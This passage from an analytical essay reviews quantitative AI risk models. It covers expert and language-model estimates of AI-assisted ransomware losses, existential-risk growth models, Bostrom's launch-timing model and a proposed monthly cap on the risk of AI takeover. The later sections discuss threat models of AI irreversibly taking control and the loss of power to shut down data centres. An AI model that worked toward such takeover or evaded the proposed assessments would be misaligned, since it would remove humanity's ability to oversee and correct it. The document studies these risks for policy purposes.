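The baseline figures rest on published data and review by a single expert for each scenario. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested this kind of review by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and warning the reviewer that some might be wrong. The reviewer objected to all three, but two of the objections were mild. When the researchers raised a figure from 50% to 85%, for example, the reviewer suggested about 60%. Such a review probably catches large errors but misses smaller ones.

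Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, made the estimates for the other eight scenarios because repeating the expert survey for each one would have taken too long. It answered as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues also compared the language model with the experts on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low, or about one-eleventh of what it should be. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The published results for the other eight scenarios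 may therefore be too low, though nobody knows whether the nine experts were right.

Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and combined the estimates using Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert per repetition avoids mixing a pessimist's answers with an optimist's.

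### Results at three levels of capability

Murray and colleagues report results for attackers without AI, attackers with the best systems of October 2025, and attackers with a system that saturates both benchmarks, meaning it solves practically all the tasks. In both AI cases, they assume that criminals have full use of the system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their security in response.

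The table shows the most likely values for ransomware attacks on small companies, with the language model's estimates in the two AI columns. The chances of success and yearly losses in those columns come from multiplying the published most likely values, a simpler method than the full simulation.

| | No AI | Best systems of October 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
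| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly loss | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $600 million |

Each factor roughly doubles at most, but the yearly loss rises almost sixfold. Such figures are uncertain. The simulation's 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion for October 2025 systems, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation.

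Estimated risk was higher with the October 2025 systems than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose again at benchmark saturation. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse. For sabotage of a large electricity network, the language model's rationale was that the AI of the time could not help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to saturate the benchmarks probably could. Risk may therefore stay fairly flat over a range of scores and then jump.

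The largest rise at the middle level was for phishing by amateurs. The language model's stated rationale was that AI already writes convincing personal emails and gathers information about their recipients. That is plausible, but neither benchmark measures these abilities. The estimate depends mostly on the language model's general assumptions about AI and only slightly on the test score.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk fell at the middle level, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But such attackers could stop using a tool that slowed them down, so this effect can hardly explain a large fall.

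The other reason is statistical. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the average of the fitted distribution is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If the language model then gives 5, 12 and 20 for attackers with AI, the most likely value rises by a fifth but the average falls to 12.2. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful. The same effect may also have hidden part of the increase in some of the other seven.

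The language model also sometimes estimated less risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions specified that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too. The total risk estimated by the human experts rose steadily with task difficulty. It rose more steeply along BountyBench than along Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench tasks are more realistic or because the five chosen tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. The steepness of a risk curve can therefore depend heavily on which benchmark it is indexed to.

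The experts also disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage at higher levels of capability, where the tasks were harder. Their estimates of probabilities stayed about as close together as before, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The experts also disagreed about what limits crime, which helps explain the pattern. Some thought skill was not the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation, since the LockBit gang asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new groups to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download.

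The language model's published 90% range narrowed in relative terms, from a top about 200 times the bottom for the October 2025 systems to about 96 times at saturation. This implies greater certainty about AI systems that did not yet exist, which is hard to justify.

### From yearly losses to a curve

None of these results is a frequency-severity curve, which would distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones with the same expected loss. For example, 128 ransomware attacks a year that cost $0.8 million each produce an expected loss of $102 million a year, and so does one $1.02 billion attack every ten years.

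The simulation's wide ranges show uncertainty about the *average* yearly loss, so they don't fill the gap. The middle range tops out at $1.7 billion, which means that, on these estimates, there is a 5% chance that the average is higher than that. It doesn't mean that one year in twenty will bring losses that large. Each run of the simulation draws one value for the average damage and applies it to every attack, so the results leave out differences in damage between attacks.

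The models do supply half of what a curve needs. Attackers × attempts × chance of success is the yearly frequency of successful attacks, λ. If D is the damage from a single attack, the height of the curve at a loss of x is

F(x) = λ × P(D ≥ x)

The estimate lacks the distribution of D, the loss per attack, which strongly affects how often very large losses occur. This can be shown with 128 successful attacks a year, an average loss of $0.8 million, and a curve of how often losses exceed a given amount that is a straight line on logarithmic axes above some minimum loss. The expected yearly loss is the same whether the slope is −1.5 or −3, but an attack that costs $10 million or more happens about once every two years with the first slope and about once in fifty years with the second.

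Murray and colleagues mention that two-level Monte Carlo would produce the full curve, but they left it out to keep the first version simple. An outer loop would draw the uncertain inputs, such as the number of groups and the shape of the damage distribution. For each draw, an inner loop would simulate individual attacks, each with its own loss, to produce one curve. The spread between the curves would show how uncertain the answer is. Repeating this at each benchmark level would give a set of capability-conditional curves.

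Data for the inner loop exist, at least for ordinary attacks. In an industry survey that Murray and colleagues used for their baseline, the mean ransom demand for companies of this size was $1.7 million and the median was $0.33 million. The mean is five times the median, which suggests that a few very large demands account for much of the total. Data on rare disasters are much scarcer, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these disasters separately.

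The models also count each victim as a separate attack, but a criminal group can use one newly discovered flaw against hundreds of companies in a few days. A curve built from separate victims would show hundreds of small losses instead of one large one. It would therefore underestimate how often large losses occur, much as adding up the Dutch dike rings underestimates how often large floods occur. AI that finds flaws quickly could make this error worse.

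Adding the nine scenarios together would not give a curve for all cyberattacks either, because each covers only a narrow part of a much larger problem and they sometimes overlap. For example, the criminals who sell stolen logins in one scenario cause most of their damage when a ransomware group buys the logins.

### When the benchmark runs out

Progress on Cybench was fast even before SaferAI published its models. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% on the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran, including nearly all of the easy ones. The BountyBench figure was already old then, because nobody had updated the public leaderboard with newer systems. More than a year later, the middle column of the table is out of date, and the saturated column is more relevant to today's strongest systems.

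The saturated column is the last, so every system that clears the hardest task gets the same estimated risk, as with the virology pass mark. All the probability ends up on the top level in the formula that connects capability levels to dates, so the time-indexed curve flattens even if systems keep getting more dangerous. Someone who looked only at the curve could easily mistake this limit of the test for an end to the hazard's growth.

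The estimate for the top level also becomes too low for the systems at that level. The language model's instructions described each task as the AI's ceiling, with errors expected on anything harder. The top-level estimate is therefore meant for an AI that can just manage the hardest task in the set, which for Cybench ranks only 38th out of 42. But the top level also includes systems well beyond that point.

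A saturated score can also overstate a system's general skill, because AI developers sometimes train on the benchmark's own data. Murray and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing only benchmarks on which the best systems still scored well below the maximum. The rule makes sense at the start of a study, but the benchmark can still become saturated later.

Adding harder tasks would extend the benchmark to higher capability levels, but experts would then have to estimate every factor again at those levels. The survey for one scenario took weeks or months, and AI can improve a lot in that time. Murray and colleagues suggest combining several tests into one underlying measure of capability, similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index. This measure can keep rising after models reach the top score on a single test. The expert estimates would still stop at the highest level surveyed, and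 going higher would require extrapolation.

### Multiplying guesses or asking directly

The ransomware model multiplies more than a dozen uncertain numbers, so its result may be no better than an expert's direct estimate of the yearly loss. If each of the nine step probabilities is 10% too high, their product is 2.4 times too high. If the 10% errors are instead as likely to be high as low, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by only about a third. But people who work in the same field and read the same reports may well err in the same direction.

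A more serious objection is that the multiplication leaves out how people react. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will join in. Companies that lose a lot of money will spend more on security, the easiest victims will run out, and governments may step in. An expert who gives a single figure for the yearly loss can roughly account for all of this, but the models treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as separate inputs and hold defences fixed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and say that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers.

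Their main argument for the method is that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people whose estimates of the yearly loss differ tenfold need to know why before they can discuss it usefully. In the expert workshop, one of the sharpest disagreements was about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom, which is a question researchers could study. Narrower questions are also easier to answer, and they show which steps defenders should concentrate on.

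Murray and colleagues accept that the detail has drawbacks. An expert asked whether a group will get into a network can draw on experience of every way in, while a model includes only the ways its builders list, and they will miss some. Experts who answer narrow questions may also picture different attacks, in which case their combined estimates do not describe any attack that could really happen.

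The argument about disagreement is a convincing reason to publish the component estimates, but it doesn't show that their product can be trusted. Murray and colleagues did not also ask the experts for a direct estimate of the total. A large gap between that estimate and the product would have shown that the model was missing something, or that the experts' overall impressions did not fit their own detailed beliefs.

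Data on real attacks could also be used to check the estimates. According to Murray and colleagues, one of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI saturates BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. The language model's estimates for small companies imply that attempts per group would rise by only a quarter, so the outcome might also help show whose estimates to trust. The test would be imperfect because criminals, police and defences all change while the AI improves. But if the rise did not occur, researchers would know which number to check first.

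## Growth models that tie risk to the level of technology

The virology and ransomware studies estimate the yearly risk from AI at a given capability level. Estimating the risk over a whole period of AI progress also requires knowing how long the world stays at each level. Economists have modelled this for technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even when it makes the next few years more dangerous. By catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so their model covers only the far right end of an F-N curve.

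### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a dangerous state (state hazard) from the risk of moving to a new state (step hazard). Asteroid strikes are a state hazard, because a longer wait makes a strike more likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates with every month at that level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with every unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

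The epidemic and ransomware estimates are of state hazards, since they give the yearly harm from people misusing systems that already exist and exclude the danger of developing the next one. *State vs step risk*, an encyclopedia entry, treats AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That is reasonable for the first launch of an AI far more capable than people, but it fits ransomware badly. The effect of speed depends heavily on how AI risk divides between state and step risk, which nobody has measured.

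### From time to capability

Let F be the level of capability and F′ the speed at which it rises. The hazard rate is then

λ = h(F) + k(F) × F′

where h(F) is the state hazard per year at level F and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, as in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The cumulative hazard H is this rate added up over time. In a short time dt, capability rises by dF = F′ × dt, so dt = dF/F′. Substituting this gives a sum over capability levels instead of dates:

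H = ∫ h(F)/F′ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The step works only if capability keeps rising, so that the world passes through each level once. In the first term, the time spent at each level is 1/F′, so doubling the speed halves the term. The speed cancels out of the second term.

For example, AI capability might rise by ten more levels, with a state hazard of 0.01 a year at every level and a step hazard of 0.01 for each new level.

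| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Levels gained per year | 1 | 2 |
| Years to gain ten levels | 10 | 5 |
| Hazard per year | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Total state hazard | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total step hazard | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 18% | 14% |

Doubling the speed raises the yearly hazard by half but lowers the total over the whole transition by a quarter. The slow path therefore looks safer on a yearly curve, even though it is more likely to end in catastrophe. A regulator who limited the hazard to 0.025 a year would allow the slow path and forbid the fast one.

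However, these totals count risk only until AI reaches the tenth level, which happens five years earlier on the fast path. If the tenth level also has a state hazard of 0.01 a year, the fast path accumulates another 0.05 by year ten, bringing both totals to 0.20. The fast path has a lower total at year ten only if the state hazard is lower at the tenth level than during the transition.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model

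Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with their simplest model, which includes only state hazard, meaning that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Technology advances without limit, and the hazard rate is always above zero. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate integrated over all future time.

If the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough as technology advances, H is finite, and faster progress lowers it by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. Otherwise H is infinite and a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed. Acceleration therefore never lowers the chance of long-term survival in this model, but stopping makes a catastrophe certain eventually because the hazard stays constant. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and it approaches zero over longer periods. Trammell and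 Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might well be lower at first, but people would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This argument holds under its assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, someone who accelerates it is relying on that trend to reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, and they use their second model to give an economic reason why the trend might reverse.

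### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Some economists think pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern known as an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to existential risk. Their hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the most that people could consume with current technology, x is the fraction of it that they do consume, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. Society gives up the rest, 1 − x, for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection.

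Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so advances in technology raise the hazard if x stays the same. They also assume that β is larger than α, so a richer society can reduce the hazard without consuming less. In their simulation, α = 1 and β = 2. If A doubles and x does not change, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep consumption constant, x halves and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half its original level.

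A planner chooses x at each date to maximise welfare, giving less weight to the future than to the present. At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the hazard falls. It can fall fast enough for long-term survival only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

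In their simulation, technology grows at 2% a year from 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, and it peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. If technology jumped ten years ahead, the yearly hazard would immediately rise by 22%, but the chance of survival would also rise, by about 0.7 percentage points.

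That is a small gain for a decade of progress, and most of the danger in the simulation comes after the hazard peaks. A 65% chance of survival means a remaining cumulative hazard of 0.43, of which only about 0.03 falls in the 25 years before the peak. The hazard then declines slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's long-run formula gives a rate of about 0.4% a year with these parameters, so the hazard takes over 170 years to halve. They chose the parameters to represent centuries of ordinary growth, so the percentages should not be applied to an AI transition that might take a few years.

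*Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Thorstad, criticises the earlier 2020 model for making risk depend on consumption, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks. The 2024 model meets this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. But it still needs somebody to pay for safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments spend far less on preventing existential catastrophe than even an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would justify. The model also has only one planner, who bears all the harm from a catastrophe and can change policy at once, whereas competing AI companies and governments each benefit from moving first and bear only part of the risk.

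### When acceleration raises the total risk

The result also depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is still A × x, but x now reflects policies and safety tools that improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances, so that x falls as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If A grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

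This may be the most important exception for AI. Passing laws, training inspectors and replacing old software in hospitals all take time, and better AI can speed up this work only so far. If AI capability advances faster but these protections do not, the world is less prepared when it reaches each level of capability, and h(F) is no longer the same on both paths.

Acceleration can also raise the total step hazard. Under the formula for H, two systems developed at once are as dangerous as two developed in turn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption by making the yearly step hazard proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ. Speed doesn't change the total if ζ is 1, but if ζ is above 1, developing several systems at once is more dangerous than developing them in sequence, and the total rises with speed.

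In the ten-level example, let the yearly step hazard be 0.01 times the square of the speed, so that ζ = 2:

| Levels gained per year | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

One level a year is now the safest speed, and either halving or doubling it raises the total by a quarter. The newer version of the paper puts more weight on this kind of result. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

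2PM's conclusion from the paper, that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," goes well beyond what Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. They say in the 2024 version that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model is by leading to strict regulation sooner. They also find that if all the danger is step hazard, a complete stop is the safest path, because the world never takes the dangerous steps.

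With an optimal planner, acceleration can lower the total even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because faster progress makes the planner spend more on safety. This result depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does. It would not hold for protective equipment that each laboratory must buy separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their treatment of step hazard is not thorough.

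The speed of growth can change when a catastrophe happens, even where it has no effect on long-term survival in the model. If γ is below 1, catastrophe is eventually certain, but a society that stagnates at a low level of technology might last a very long time first. Rapid growth could quickly bring it to a permanently higher hazard and shorten its life expectancy.

Models of AI development add a stock of safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses such a model to study agreements to restrain AI. During a pause in development, step hazard stops, while state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability and falls as researchers learn more. Slower development therefore prolongs exposure to state hazard but gives researchers more time to reduce both hazards. In the first example, with ζ = 1, the slow and fast paths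 have the same total hazard, about 0.11, if safety research halves both hazards every five years. The slow path is safer if research reduces the hazards faster than that, and the fast path is safer if it reduces them more slowly.

### Indexing by launch date

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) studies the same trade-off for one large step, the launch of an AI far more capable than people. The risk is a single probability that applies at launch. On a time-indexed curve, it would appear as a spike in the launch year, and delaying the launch would make the spike later and lower.

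Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they live for another 40 years on average, which corresponds to a mortality rate m₀ of 2.5% a year. A successful launch of superintelligence brings medicine that cuts the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400 a year, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, and a failed launch kills everyone. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of failure was below about 97%.

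When waiting is possible, the answer depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk at launch falls exponentially, P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), and calculates the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life. Setting the derivative to zero shows that waiting a little longer pays as long as

r × P(t) > m₀ × (1 − P(t)) − m₁

The left side is the rate at which waiting lowers the launch risk. The right side is the rate at which people die while waiting, weighted by the probability that the launch would have succeeded, minus a small correction for the time they live while they wait.

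For example, suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% of its value each year. Waiting one month lowers it by about 0.18 percentage points. The chance of dying that month is about 0.21%, and multiplying by the 80% chance of a successful launch gives 0.17%. Waiting is therefore slightly better until the launch risk falls to 18.6%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
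|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The optimal wait before launch is short when safety work achieves very little, because waiting gains little, and when safety work is very quick, because it is soon finished. It is longest between these extremes. Even waits that look reasonable can end in a launch at a risk no industrial regulator would consider. With safety progress of 10% a year, for example, the model's optimal policy is to launch with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

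The delays are sensitive to assumptions about what people value. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 8 months for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The wait rises to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, but drops to zero if life after a successful launch is also twice as good. Adding a third assumption, that each extra year matters less the longer a person lives, brings the wait to 1.1 years.

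Safety progress is also unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it in their research. In a version of the model with this burst of progress, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Another version adds safety tests with uncertain results. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance.

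All this assumes that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over it and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as work moving to less careful countries. He says that his paper does not by itself support any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

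Commenters on LessWrong raised further objections to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and many want their children to do well and the world to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and described the paper as an analysis of one part of a more complicated moral view. The user cousin_it objected that the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would make a failed launch worse and favour longer waits.

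Counting only people now alive makes the best wait before launch much shorter. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already compared the risk of launching with the background risk of waiting. Bostrom's calculation uses ordinary mortality, 2.5% a year, as the background risk. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would instead use the risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and if the launch risk is the same 20% falling by 10% a year, with no danger after a successful launch, the best wait is 29 years instead of 8 months. By then the launch risk is below 1%.

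## A monthly cap on catastrophic risk

Growth models describe how the hazard might change as AI improves, but not who would measure it or when anyone would have to act. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that outside assessors estimate how much existential risk each leading AI company will create over a coming period, and that the US government require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. Existential risk here means the risk that AI permanently takes control from humanity, possibly followed by extinction.

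The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wrote the proposal in about a week in response to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In that open letter, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development.

The cap is the most demanding of the group's four options. The others are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power reserved for customers and for published safety research, and a ban on using AI models less than about nine months old for AI research. These three are easier to check, but they slow a company down whether or not its work is dangerous. Under a risk cap, a company could move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to choose a safer design even if that design was ten times less efficient.

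### How the assessment would work

The government would require companies to admit several assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk from everything a company does during a stated future period, including training and internally using unreleased models. The company's official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company.

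An ordinary average gives high estimates a lot of influence. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7% and the company fails a 1% cap, although only one assessor thinks it is above the cap. The median would put it exactly at the cap. Disagreement on this scale is plausible, since the middle half of answers in one of the epidemic surveys spanned a factor of 200. The choice of assessors could therefore affect the result as much as anything the company does.

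On an F-N plot, the cap would be a single point at the far right. The AI Futures Project would prefer limits at several levels of severity, from catastrophe to extinction. Together, those limits would amount to a criterion line for AI.

### The arithmetic behind 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's worked example covers the takeoff, the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, assessors think the takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. They also think the cap could reduce that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says that, with three leading companies, a 40% risk means an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

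We can reproduce that figure by converting the 40% risk into a cumulative hazard, −ln(0.6) = 0.51, and dividing by 18 months and three companies, which gives 0.0095, or about 1%. For the 75% risk at full speed, the cumulative hazard is 1.39 and the average is 2.6% per company per month. However, 18 months is the length of the takeoff without the cap. If the cap stretched it to 30 months, keeping the total risk at 40% would require an average of less than 0.6% per company per month.

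A limit of 1% sounds strict partly because it applies to one company for one month. If three companies each run that risk every month for a year, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%, so the yearly risk is about 30%.

| Time at 1% per company per month | Total risk, three companies | Total risk, four companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 38% |
| 18 months | 42% | 51% |
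| 30 months | 60% | 70% |

The last column shows that, as with the Dutch per-site limits, a new competitor raises the total even if every company stays within its own limit.

The table treats the risk in each month and at each company as independent. If the true monthly risk is instead equally likely to be zero at every company or 2% at every company, the average is still 1%, but the yearly risk for three companies is 26% rather than 30%.

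The AI Futures Project expects the early part of the takeoff to be less dangerous than the later part, so it says the maximum monthly cap would have to be higher than the 1% average. But its sample rule requires companies to stay below 1% in every month. A regulator would have to decide whether 1% is the average or the maximum, because the total risk could differ greatly between the two.

The group also compares its figure with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high, and the harm would be far greater than the loss of an aircraft. The group calls its threshold "enormously high", but thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so fast. It bases the number on what the United States could achieve alone without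 losing its lead, and would tighten it if China regulated too. The cap is therefore a judgment about what is feasible, and is not evidence that a 40% chance of takeover is tolerable.

### Objections to the cap

An assessor would first need to know what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project expects AI to gain power in steps, so there may be no obvious moment when control is lost. An early sign would be that a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centre, and a late one would be more than a billion deaths. By then, governments may have lost the power to intervene. Early signs are more useful but vaguer, and people may not agree on them. A 1% limit on losing control of a data centre is also much stricter than a 1% limit on a billion deaths, so the number depends on which sign is chosen.

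The group concedes that the scheme depends on competent assessors producing accurate numbers. Existing outside assessments, such as one by the evaluator METR, contain no numerical estimates of the risk. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias in an assessor's judgment would be hard to prove, whereas an auditor can check how much computing power a company gives to its customers. The group worries that a badly run cap could displace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate.

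A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that will take years to produce results. It may not count harms that a company causes indirectly, for example when a competitor steals its model and continues development elsewhere.

In November 2026 the group's own blog published an argument against this approach, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). It considers a version in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to make judgments that have no principled basis, under strong pressure to let development continue, and the result would probably be dangerous development with official approval.

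Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The August proposal partly avoids this objection because assessors would forecast the risk and look at more than deployment. But they would still have to foresee the danger early enough for a company to slow down.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that any purely American rule could make the risk very small. Reducing it that far would take many years of slower development, while the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

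### Safety knowledge in Gan's model

Whether a cap could work within a year or so of delay depends on how much protection safety research can produce in that time. Gan built a model of this from the group's worked example. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

As in the growth models, the bracket is the sum of state hazard, h(F), and step hazard, k(F) × F′, before any protection from safety research. Here, capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when AI outperforms top experts. F′ is the monthly increase in F.

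S is the stock of safety knowledge, which includes methods for training, inspecting and testing AI systems. Gan measures it by the protection it provides. S = 0 means no protection, and each additional 0.69 halves the hazard. The factor e^(−S) applies to both kinds of hazard and to every later model, so early research continues to protect against stronger systems. If safety knowledge protected equally well against catastrophes of every size, it would lower the whole F-N curve without changing its shape.

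Anyone who draws a capability-conditional curve therefore also has to state how much a company has learned about safety, just as the epidemic forecasters had to state which safeguards were in place.

In Gan's scenario, a company normally spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 45% on customers and 5% on safety research. At that rate, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and halving the hazard takes about eight months. Using all the company's computing power for safety would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, which is only 2.7 times as fast. The gain is limited because half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns.

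The 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks, the three companies and the year of possible delay are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan adds further assumptions, including that state and step hazard are equally large at full speed and that computing power doubles every six months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard is assigned to the upper half of the capability range. Gan presents the results as consequences of these judgments, not as estimates of the actual risk.

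Gan chose the productivity of safety research, on which the main results depend, so that a year's pause would reproduce the group's guess of a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan represents the capped takeoff as a 12-month pause at the start, followed by development at the usual pace. S rises by 1.03 during the pause, which reduces the later cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds about 0.02, so the total is 0.51, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

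### One path against one ceiling

Gan compares the hazard on the full-speed path with a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6% per company. The hazard starts at 0.0047 a month, crosses the ceiling at month 13.1, and ends at 1.20 a month. The other rows below follow from Gan's formulas.

| Month | Hazard per month | Multiple of the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe so far |
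|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0047 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.035 | 0.7 | 15% |
| 13.1 | 0.049 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 15 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 29% |
| 17 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 52% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 24 | 75% |

At the start, the hazard is about a tenth of the ceiling. Its average over the 18 months is 1.39/18 = 0.077, which is 1.6 times the ceiling, and its final value is 24 times the ceiling. Whether the path passes therefore depends on which of these values the regulator uses.

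The path stays within the limit for more than 13 months and then exceeds it by a rapidly growing margin, so a reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that a modest improvement would be enough. About 85% of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 4.9 months. AI also covers the upper half of the capability range in roughly the last three months, because stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors.

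If the hazard stayed at its final rate of 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%, compared with 4.8% at the ceiling.

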